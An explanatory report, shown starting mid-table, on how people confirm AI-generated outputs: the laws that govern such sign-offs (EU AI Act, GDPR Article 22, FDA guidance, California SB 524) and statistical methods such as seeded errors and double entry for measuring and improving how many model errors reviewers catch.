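| *Lacey* brief | Yes, by looking up each case | A person whose job was to check | The judge's appointee |

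Draft One has more of the intended design than the other two. It marks missing facts, shows the source and requires the officer to sign. Until recently it lacked the log, so a police chief could not tell whether a department's officers were careful. The errors involving the frog and the invented threat are known because someone happened to talk about them.

Cigna's records were good enough to expose the problem. The doctors were trained to judge claims, but the program gave them nothing to judge and let them sign off on 50 at once. Better doctors or an on-screen warning wouldn't have helped. Spending one minute on each file would have taken 5,000 hours instead of 100, so a real review would have removed most of the saving that made the program attractive.

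The lawyers had none of these excuses. Searching for all 27 citations would have taken perhaps half an hour, and their reputations and money were at stake. But the outline passed between two firms, and each could assume that the other had done the search. Software could have done part of it. One program already blocks officers from submitting a police report with an unfilled blank, and software could just as easily block lawyers from exporting a brief with a citation that matches no known case. This check would catch invented decisions, but a lawyer would still have to read the real ones to make sure they support the argument.

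## Who answers for a confirmed output

Confirming a proposal turns a model's words into somebody's statement, decision or professional judgement. When a police report is drafted with AI, California law explicitly treats only the version the officer signs as the officer's statement.

The laws described here put duties on the user who confirms an output, the vendor that designed the screen, and the employer that bought the program and decided how many items one person has to confirm. These laws differ in what has to happen before a click counts as human judgement.

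In an invented example, a company receives 400 job applications. A vendor's program scores them and proposes rejecting 340, and a recruiter confirms each rejection.

### The overseer in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The recruitment program would probably count as high-risk, while a program that codes invoices normally wouldn't.

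Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable an overseer to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. It must also enable them to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. These requirements apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

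Awareness of automation bias is the weakest item on the list in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The students in Skitka's flight simulation thought their computer aid was less reliable than it was and still followed most of its wrong instructions. Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no minimum time per decision, maximum workload or minimum rate of catching errors.

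The provider can build the measures into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it, but it does not control how much time that organisation gives its staff for checking. In hiring software, for example, the provider can show each application beside its score, but only the employer can decide whether the recruiter gets an afternoon or a week to read the applications.

The article goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, so the second person can't just approve what the first has signed. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

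None of these duties applies yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. The deadline for stand-alone systems, such as the recruitment program, is 2 December 2027. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market get a grace period, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows a separate deadline of August 2030 for those intended for public authorities.

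### When a person's decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An employer might think a decision falls outside this rule if a recruiter clicks Reject.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made that argument riskier in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. The company described its method in broad terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

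In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU rejected this division of roles. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU held that the score therefore played a determining role, so producing it was itself an automated decision under Article 22. It reasoned that the applicant would otherwise lose her protection, because the bank generally didn't have the information she was entitled to and the scoring company, which had it, wouldn't have to provide it.

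The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The court didn't ask whether anyone at the bank had the power to say yes. If customers follow the program nearly every time, a vendor can't rely on a contract clause that gives them the final decision. Boardman writes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply now falls on the company that makes the score, not just on the lender.

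The judgment doesn't set a percentage of agreement above which a human decision counts as automated, or a test for how much review is enough. It also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so it applies less directly to a tool an employer builds for itself. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, revised in 2018, come closer to a test. Under them, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

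A recruiter who agrees with 98% of the proposed rejections might still meet that standard. To prove it, the employer would need evidence other than the clicks, such as a record of what the recruiter read and cases where they overruled the program.

Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person has the right to get a human to intervene, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. If the recruiter's employer can meet these conditions, it could say that a program made the 340 rejections and have a person properly review the ones that applicants contest. This may be more honest than claiming that somebody considered them all.

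The European Commission has proposed changing the GDPR, including Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped the changes to that article. Member states have since agreed on a negotiating position, but according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, talks with the European Parliament have yet to begin. The current Article 22 therefore still applies.

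### Independent review in US medical software

In the United States, a professional's ability to check a recommendation can decide whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. Congress excluded some programs that support clinical decisions from this category. To be excluded, a program must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision rather than direct it. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

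The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets that last condition. The guidance isn't binding, and a company can meet the condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended users and patients, the required inputs, and, in plain language, how the developers built and tested the software. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and anything missing, corrupted or unexpected in the data. In one example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure, shows how the patient matches the criteria in the practice guidelines, and indicates whether an expected input was missing from the record. This resembles the labelled empty field that helps users notice omissions.

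The FDA also warns against showing too much information. It recommends putting what is most relevant to the decision first and making the rest available on request.

It is the only one of these rules that deals directly with time. Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can't meet the condition, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis. A program that predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke may go unregulated, but one that predicts that risk for the next 24 hours still counts as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't said when a decision becomes "time critical".

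One of the examples closely resembles a confirmation step. A program takes a radiologist's written findings and proposes a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation. A professional then reviews, revises and finalises the summary. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this program if it meets the other criteria and only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The rules would apply if the program analysed the image itself.

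The condition concerns what the software is intended to let doctors do, so a product can meet it even if few doctors review anything. The physicians in Biro's simulation could have questioned every drafted reply, but they missed two thirds of the planted errors. The FDA says some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the condition. A test that included wrong recommendations would be more informative than one that only asked doctors whether they understood the screen.

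### California's law on police reports

California's SB 524 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025), requires every police agency to have a policy on reports written fully or partly with AI. Such a report must name each AI program used and prominently state that AI wrote all or part of it. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

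The agency must also keep the first draft, and a record of who used the program and which recordings it drew on, for as long as it keeps the report. The law defines the first draft as the initial text that AI alone produced, which Draft One used to discard.

An earlier version of the bill, available from LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft. The final law doesn't require a log of edits, but anyone with the first draft and the signed report can compare them. EFF supported the law partly because this comparison would let judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote. It can't show whether the officer checked the parts they left unchanged. The law doesn't require officers to replay the recording or keep a record of whether they did.

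Kate Chatfield of the California Public Defenders Association warned in a California State Senate press release that police narratives too often "become the default truth". A defence lawyer who sees the disclosure at least knows that there is a first draft to ask for.

### The case against relying on an overseer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people can't reliably do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the promise of oversight legitimises systems that an agency might otherwise have had to fix or abandon. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public decides whether to accept it.

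Green's argument about governments also applies to the FDA's rule, which can exempt a program from device regulation partly because a doctor is expected to review its output. If the review catches few errors, the patient has neither a regulated device nor an effective check. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint about Europe, that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

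In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. After a failure, the blame falls on the nearest person, who may have had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the plane. Blame fell largely on the pilots, although long reliance on automation had given them little practice for such a situation.

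A confirmation step can easily leave the person who clicked to take the blame for a mistake that others helped cause. Suppose a clinic's targets leave a nurse ten seconds to check each drafted reply, and the nurse confirms one that recommends a dangerous dose. The log contains the nurse's name and the time of the click, but not the targets or the manager who set them.

### What naming a person can achieve

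The best reply to both critics is that removing the named person would often make things worse. A person who has to sign an output has a reason to check it, and anyone harmed by the result knows whom to ask about it. If nobody has signed, a patient or defendant may have to argue with a vendor they have never dealt with.

Based on the invoice figures, a clerk who would catch 80% of the wrong codes gains from checking only if the personal penalty for a missed error is as bad as losing more than about 7 minutes. If the penalty is currently embarrassment equivalent to five minutes, a signature that raises it to ten makes checking a better choice for the clerk than clicking through. But if the evidence is so poor that the clerk would catch only 5%, the threshold rises to about 100 minutes. A heavier penalty then mostly adds to the blame, and the money would be better spent on showing the evidence.

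Complaints also work only if people know that a program was involved and can reach somebody who can change the result. Even then, many won't complain. Cigna expected few of its patients to appeal, and an applicant whom the recruiter wrongly rejects may never suspect an error.

The reply meets Elish's objection only if the signer has real control, and Green's only if someone has shown that the signer catches errors. If neither is true, the signature still identifies a person but does little to protect anyone affected by the output.

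### Time, evidence, authority and records

No single rule covers everything a designer needs to provide.

| Rule | Time | Evidence | Authority to refuse | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | No minimum | Overseer can interpret the output and knows the system's limits | Overseer can override the output and stop the system | Not in this article |
| GDPR, Article 22 and guidelines | No minimum | Reviewer considers all relevant data | Reviewer can change the decision | Organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance (Article 5) |
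| FDA guidance | Time-critical decisions don't qualify | Basis, inputs and missing data | Professional relies on their own judgement | None for individual decisions |
| SB 524 | No minimum | None required on the screen | Officer must vouch for the facts | First draft, user and recordings |

The employer should work out how long checking will take before it sets the deadline. If reading an application properly takes three minutes, confirming 340 rejections takes 17 hours. A recruiter with a four-hour afternoon has about 42 seconds for each. The program could show these figures to the manager who sets the deadline, and limit how many items it sends to one person in a day.

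The recruiter needs to see the application itself and a list of anything the program couldn't read, not just a score and a summary by the same model. If the program fails to read the second page of a CV, its summary of the first page may still be accurate, and only a notice about the unread page would reveal the problem.

**Authority to refuse.** Rejecting a proposal shouldn't take much more work than accepting it, or need a manager's permission. In the emissions experiment, people marked fewer readings as wrong when they had to type the correct value, so the program could let users reject an item first and fix it later. Employers shouldn't reward people for agreeing with the model. A recruiter who notices that the program marks down every foreign degree needs a way to stop the whole batch and reopen the rejections already sent, because overruling one application at a time won't fix the cause.

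To protect the signer as well as the public, a log of confirmations should include more than the draft, user and recordings that SB 524 covers. It should also show how many items the person had to confirm that day, how long each was open and whether the source was available. An investigator can then tell a careless nurse from one who had ten seconds per message.

Such logs contain personal data, which the GDPR doesn't allow organisations to keep longer than necessary. California's rule offers a sensible default, which is to keep the draft for exactly as long as the final record.

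## Measuring the catch rate and repairing the step

Suppose two firms use a program that proposes account codes for invoices, and the clerks at both accept 97% of the proposals without editing them. At the first firm, the model gets 3% of the codes wrong and the clerks correct every one. At the second, the model gets 10% wrong, and the clerks change 3% of the codes, including some that were right. The click logs show the same acceptance rate at both firms, but the first firm's books contain no wrong codes, while more than 7% of the second firm's codes are wrong.

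### What the acceptance rate can rule out

The acceptance rate becomes informative once somebody has measured the model error rate. Call the acceptance rate a, the model error rate p and the catch rate c. The errors that users catch make up a share pc of all proposals. To catch an error, a user has to edit or reject the proposal, and users edit or reject only a share 1 − a. So pc can't be larger than 1 − a, which means that

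c ≤ (1 − a)/p.

At the second firm, the catch rate is at most 0.03/0.10, or 30%. It would reach 30% only if every change the clerks made had fixed a real error, so the true figure is probably lower.

The limit can show that a confirmation step catches too few errors, but it can't show that the step catches enough. When p is smaller than 1 − a, the formula gives a number above 100%, which places no limit on the catch rate. This is probably true of Claude Code's permission prompts, which users approve 97% of the time.

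The model's error rate is an estimate. If an expert finds 20 wrong codes in a random sample of 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 15%, which puts the upper limit on the catch rate anywhere from about 45% down to 20%. Even this wide a range may be enough to compare confirmation with hand coding. If clerks get 2% of codes wrong when coding by hand, they would have to catch at least 70% of the model's errors to do as well when confirming. That is above even the 45% limit, so the second firm already knows that confirmation leaves more errors than hand coding.

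### What to keep and who should review it

To measure the catch rate, the program must keep the original proposal, the final version and the source as it stood at the time. An expert then reviews a random sample of all proposals, including those that users accepted. The expert should work out the right code from the invoice before seeing either version, because a proposal could influence them as easily as it influenced the clerk.

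Comparing the expert's answers with both versions might give this result for 500 invoices:

| | Final code right | Final code wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal right | 446 | 4 |
| Proposal wrong | 15 | 35 |

The clerks caught 15 of the 50 wrong proposals, or 30%. They also turned four correct codes into wrong ones, so 39 invoices (7.8%) ended up wrong. The usual formula for the residual error rate, which leaves out those four, would give 7%.

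A drafted letter has no single right answer, so the expert can instead list the facts it must contain, then mark the two versions without knowing which is which. Experts miss things too, so two of them should work separately on an important measurement. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* describes a similar arrangement in which two people enter trial data independently and a third resolves the differences.

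Many teams prefer numbers the program can log by itself. One is edit distance, the number of characters or words someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the proposal into the final version. It measures editing load reasonably well but is a poor measure of errors. Correcting a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg removes one character, while rewriting a greeting may change thirty. Some physicians in Biro's simulation also edited a faulty draft without removing the error.

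Review time is useful mainly when it is very short, because nobody can read a 200-word draft and its source in two seconds. If a proposal stays on the screen for four minutes, the user may have been checking it carefully or may have been away from the desk. Liu and colleagues logged clicks, scrolling, key presses, copying, pasting and switches to other windows, and counted three seconds without activity as idle time. That rule helps to exclude absences, but it can also count reading as idle time, because people may sit still for three seconds while reading a sentence. A log of whether the user opened the source before accepting would be more informative, though it still can't show that they understood it.

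### Planting errors and counting the catches

The fewer errors a model makes, the more proposals an expert has to review to find a given number of them. If the model gets 1% of the codes wrong, an expert has to review about 10,000 proposals to find 100 errors. Testers can instead use seeded errors, which are known mistakes they place among the real proposals whenever they need them.

Small tests give very imprecise answers. If users catch 8 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 61%. If they catch 40 of 100, the interval is about 31% to 50%. These figures come from the Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the simplest formula. With x errors caught out of n, r = x/n and z = 1.96, its ends are

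[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Even if users catch all 20 of 20 seeded errors, the true catch rate could still be 84%. Showing that a repair has worked takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, a firm needs roughly 100 seeded errors before the change and another 100 after it.

If one invoice in every 50 contains a seeded error, a clerk who handles 200 invoices a day needs 25 working days to see 100 seeded errors. Ten clerks together need two and a half days. But if some of the ten are much more careful than others, the interval for the team should be wider than the formula gives, because ten errors seen by one clerk provide less information than ten seen by different clerks.

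Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes the model makes. The tester can find examples in the expert reviews and introduce the same kinds of error into correct proposals. In the emissions experiment, workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of errors that depended on the rules. If a model made both kinds equally often, the true catch rate would be about 57%, but a test that planted only wrong digits would give a rate of 82%.

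A catch rate measured on one group of people may also be wrong for another. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, staff found or avoided a median of 6 of 8 items, but only 55% identified a documented allergy. Physicians were more likely to notice the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were better at checking expiry dates.

A user who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* distinguishes four outcomes for an airport screener, depending on whether the bag contains a threat and whether the screener thinks it does. A test of a confirmation step should likewise count the correct proposals that users reject or spoil.

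### False threats in real luggage

Airports already plant errors in live work. Threat image projection inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's real bag. When the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that it was a projection. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require the system. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who detect too few projections must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

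Screeners at the European airport in the study detected 88% of the projected threats, but they may do worse with real ones. In a sample of 600 projections, 51 screeners judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene. For example, some weapons passed through the heel of a shoe, and a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where nobody would hide it. These problems affected 65% of the projections onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those onto bags. A screener who spots a projection because it looks artificial gets credit for a detection without having searched the bag. A test invoice would be just as easy to spot if it came from a supplier nobody had heard of.

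Planted targets can also keep people attentive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for rare letters among similar ones. Adding planted targets raised detection of the real ones from 68.0% to 75.6% in one experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in another, with hardly any false alarms. But when students had to look for two letters and only one was planted, they didn't get better at detecting the other. Planting wrong account codes is therefore unlikely to help clerks notice wrong dates.

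Those experiments planted one target for every three ordinary displays. A firm that did the same would add a third to its clerks' checking. Planting one error in every 100 invoices is enough to measure the catch rate, but there is little reason to expect it to keep clerks alert. If a firm does plant enough errors to keep them alert, their catch rate will probably fall when the planting stops.

Becker and colleagues cite research in which threat detection rose at airports that had adopted projection, compared with airports that hadn't. Screeners also reported that projection made their work more engaging. But the airports that adopted it may also have differed in training or staffing, and because performance data on the system are classified, outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

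### Keeping planted errors out of live records

A seeded wrong dose could reach a patient if a nurse approves it, whereas missing a projected image of a gun does no harm because there is no gun in the bag. The program therefore has to block every seeded item from taking effect, whatever the user clicks, and then replace it with the correct proposal. It should also count the seeded items each day and raise an alarm if it has placed more than it removed. Blocking the final step isn't enough if another program has already copied the seeded proposal into a report or notification.

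When a missed error could injure someone, the test should run in a separate copy of the software. Gleason, Kidu and colleagues (2026) describe such a copy for patients' messages in *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*. It runs inside the institution's firewall but has no connection to the live health record, so clinicians can look at drafted replies to real messages without any risk of sending them. The team tried it with 6,941 messages from 497 patients. They planted no errors, but a similar system would be a safe place to do so. It does create a privacy risk. The program that masked names and other identifiers missed about 5% of them, so the team continued to treat every message as confidential. Users of a separate copy also know that they are in a test, and may check more carefully than usual.

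Seeding can also reduce users' trust. Someone who discovers a secret test may feel tricked, and someone who finds a real error may assume it is another test and not report it. It seems better to tell users that the program plants errors and to reveal each one as soon as they have made their decision. Managers should be cautious about judging individuals by the results, since 20 seeded errors are too few to distinguish a clerk who catches a quarter of errors from one who catches more than half.

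### Validation before the user looks

Software should catch some errors before they reach the user. It can check that an account code exists, that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, or that a cited case is in a database. These checks run on every item, and fatigue doesn't affect them. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check stopped far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did.

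But simple rules catch only values that are impossible or inconsistent. *The Lothian Birth Cohort 1936*, a study of ageing, compared 100 questionnaires with what staff had typed into the database. Most of the errors were in answers on a scale from 1 to 5, which were sometimes off by one point. A program that only checks whether an answer is between 1 and 5 would accept all of them.

Good validation can lower the measured catch rate. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 proposals. Users catch 80% of the 50 obvious errors and 30% of the 50 subtle ones, so they catch 55 and miss 45. If the firm adds validation that removes all the obvious errors, users see only the subtle ones and catch 15 of the 50. The catch rate drops from 55% to 30%, but 35 errors remain instead of 45. A firm should judge this repair by the residual error rate.

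### Independent work followed by comparison

In most confirmation steps, the user compares a proposal with its source by eye. Researchers who type in data have long had an alternative, double entry, in which someone enters the data a second time and the computer highlights any differences.

*Double Entry and Read Aloud Identify More Errors than Visual Checking* (Johnson, Verenikina and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of checking 680 entries containing planted errors. Students who entered the data again left an average of 0.47 errors, those who listened as somebody read the paper aloud left 1.14, and those who compared the screen with the paper left 12.42. The study had only 38 students, with seven in the read-aloud group, but the difference between double entry and visual checking was statistically significant.

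*Preventing human error* (Barchard and Pace, 2011) reports a similar result from a larger experiment with 195 students. Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and it wasn't significantly better than entering the data once without checking. This is discouraging for anyone who relies on confirmation by eye, although copying printed values is a narrower task than judging a model's answer.

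Many researchers avoid double entry because it is slow. In *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) tested a faster method, having people read each value aloud to themselves while checking it. Among the 412 students tested, double entry was slower but was again the most accurate method. It could still go wrong when people made the two entries match each other instead of the original sheet. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving the mismatches to a new person.

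A language model can supply one of the two entries. In a systematic review, two people usually extract the same data separately and then settle their differences. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose replacing the second extractor with a model, so that the second person would only reconcile the differences between the model and the first person.

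One study compared Elicit and ChatGPT with data that people had already extracted twice from 30 articles. Each tool made 90 extractions. Elicit got 92% right and ChatGPT 89%, counting answers with one missing data point as right. On the review-specific item, each review's main outcome, Elicit got only 77% right and ChatGPT 80%. The study used the versions available in July 2024, so newer models may well do better.

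The proposal depends on the model and the person making different mistakes, because if both give the same wrong answer there is no mismatch to reconcile. In the study, at least one of the tools made an error in 20 of the extractions, but they made the same error in only one. That is encouraging, but it compares one tool with another, and a confusing table might well mislead a model and a person in the same way. Helms Andersen and colleagues didn't test the full procedure, so they have no figures for how long it takes or how many errors remain after reconciliation.

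Independent work saves time only where two people were already doing the task. In the invoice example, the clerk would go back to coding every invoice by hand, at 60 seconds each. If the model were wrong on 5% of invoices and the clerk on 2%, they would disagree on about 7%. If somebody settled 90% of those disagreements correctly, about 0.8% of invoices would stay wrong. A careful clerk who only confirms proposals leaves 1% wrong and needs just 17 seconds per invoice, while a careless one leaves 3.25% wrong. Like the answer-first design, independent entry therefore suits a single field where errors are expensive, such as the bank account number.

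### A second checker

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to the patient. In an independent check, each nurse works from the original order without knowing what the other has found. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that can influence the second, for example by asking "this is 5 ml, isn't it?"

In the study reported in *Double checking and medication administration errors*, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. According to *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review that discusses the results, the nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. Most were primed, and primed checks did not significantly reduce errors, so an administrator who counted signatures would have wrongly concluded that the rule was working.

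*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes how primed checks arose on children's wards. The rules required two signatures, but the wards had too few staff and too little time for two separate checks. Some nurses also thought familiar medicines didn't need a second check. One said of a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is usually true, which makes the habit hard to break.

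In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), nurses in a simulation found more errors when two of them checked, although they still missed many. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* found too little evidence to conclude that double checks reduce errors in practice, partly because most studies didn't establish whether the checks were independent.

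Software can enforce independent checks better than a rule on a hospital ward can. It can give the second person the source and an empty field, hide the first person's answer, and compare the two answers afterwards. If it shows the second person a proposal that a colleague has already approved, it primes them to agree.

### Limits on volume

No checking method works if people have no time for it. The nurses' primed checks were partly a response to short staffing, and reviewers at the software company that doubled its output approved more code without comment as the queue grew. These cases support limiting the number of items each person checks, but only indirectly, because neither tested such a limit.

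A firm can run that test itself by placing seeded errors at random points in the working day. Random placement prevents fast or careless clerks from receiving more of their seeded errors late in the session. If clerks catch 60% of the errors in their first 50 invoices and 40% after their 150th, the firm has grounds for a limit in between. A limit that leaves the deadline unchanged will just move the unread invoices to somebody else, so the firm could also hire more people, extend the deadline or stop asking clerks to confirm items where an error would do little harm.

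### Sampled audits

An audit of a small sample can show where full checking is worthwhile. In *The Stroke Outcomes Study 2 (SOS2)*, researchers re-entered 10% of their data and found an error rate of 9.6%. One psychiatric interview accounted for 80% of the errors, because staff had to transfer its scores from a 32-page booklet to a separate sheet. The researchers then checked that form for all remaining patients.

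The Lothian team found 41 wrong entries in 34,500 cells (0.12%) and, unlike the other team, decided that a complete check wasn't necessary. Both teams used the sample to decide how much more checking to do, which is a better use of it than producing a yearly accuracy figure.

One audit isn't enough for a new system. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in which staff entered the main data twice. After a year, the errors seemed very minor, so the organisers asked whether double entry was still necessary. They kept it after finding that error rates had taken six to seven months to settle and varied considerably between forms. A firm that audits its confirmation step in the first month, while everyone is curious about the new feature, could easily overestimate or underestimate the long-term catch rate.

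An audit finds errors only after they have taken effect, so it suits errors that someone can still correct, such as a wrong account code.

### Withdrawing the feature

If none of these repairs brings the step up to the standard of work done by hand, the firm should switch the feature off. But a low catch rate alone doesn't prove that people would do better without the model, as Skitka's flight simulation showed.

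A direct test is to withhold the proposal on a random share of items, let people do those by hand, and compare the time and errors with those for confirmed items. Distinguishing an error rate of 2% by hand from 3.25% with confirmation takes about 2,600 expert-reviewed invoices in each group, so a small firm may have to settle for the bound on the catch rate and a modest number of seeded errors.

The firm should agree in advance on what result would make it withdraw the feature and who can make that decision. Otherwise it may keep the step out of caution. A nurse in the study of children's wards described asking managers to drop the second check for oral medicines, which had become a formality. They refused immediately. The firm can also withdraw the feature one part at a time. If the model gets dates right but amounts wrong, it can keep filling in the dates and leave the amounts blank.

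### A checklist for an existing confirmation step

| Question | What to ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the model wrong? | Expert review of a random sample, by field, since the last model update | One overall accuracy figure from the vendor |
| Could users be catching enough? | (1 − a)/p, compared with the catch rate the firm needs | A limit below the catch rate needed to match hand work |
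| What share of errors do users catch? | About 100 natural or realistic seeded errors, with an interval | A test with 20 errors, or with absurd ones |
| Which errors do they miss? | Separate results for wrong values, omissions and errors of judgement | Seeded errors of one kind only |
| Do users damage correct proposals? | A count of correct proposals that users rejected or made wrong | Nobody has looked |
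| Is the evidence at hand? | A log of how often users open the source | The source is in another system |
| Is there time to check? | Items per day multiplied by a measured careful checking time | More hours of checking than hours in the shift |
| Does software catch what it can? | A list of the rules that run before the user sees a proposal | Users correcting totals or codes that don't exist |
| Is the second check independent? | The screen that the second person sees | It shows the first person's answer |
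| Would people do better by hand? | Time and errors on a random share of items without proposals | No figures for hand work |
| When would the firm stop? | A written threshold and the name of the person who decides | The feature can only expand |
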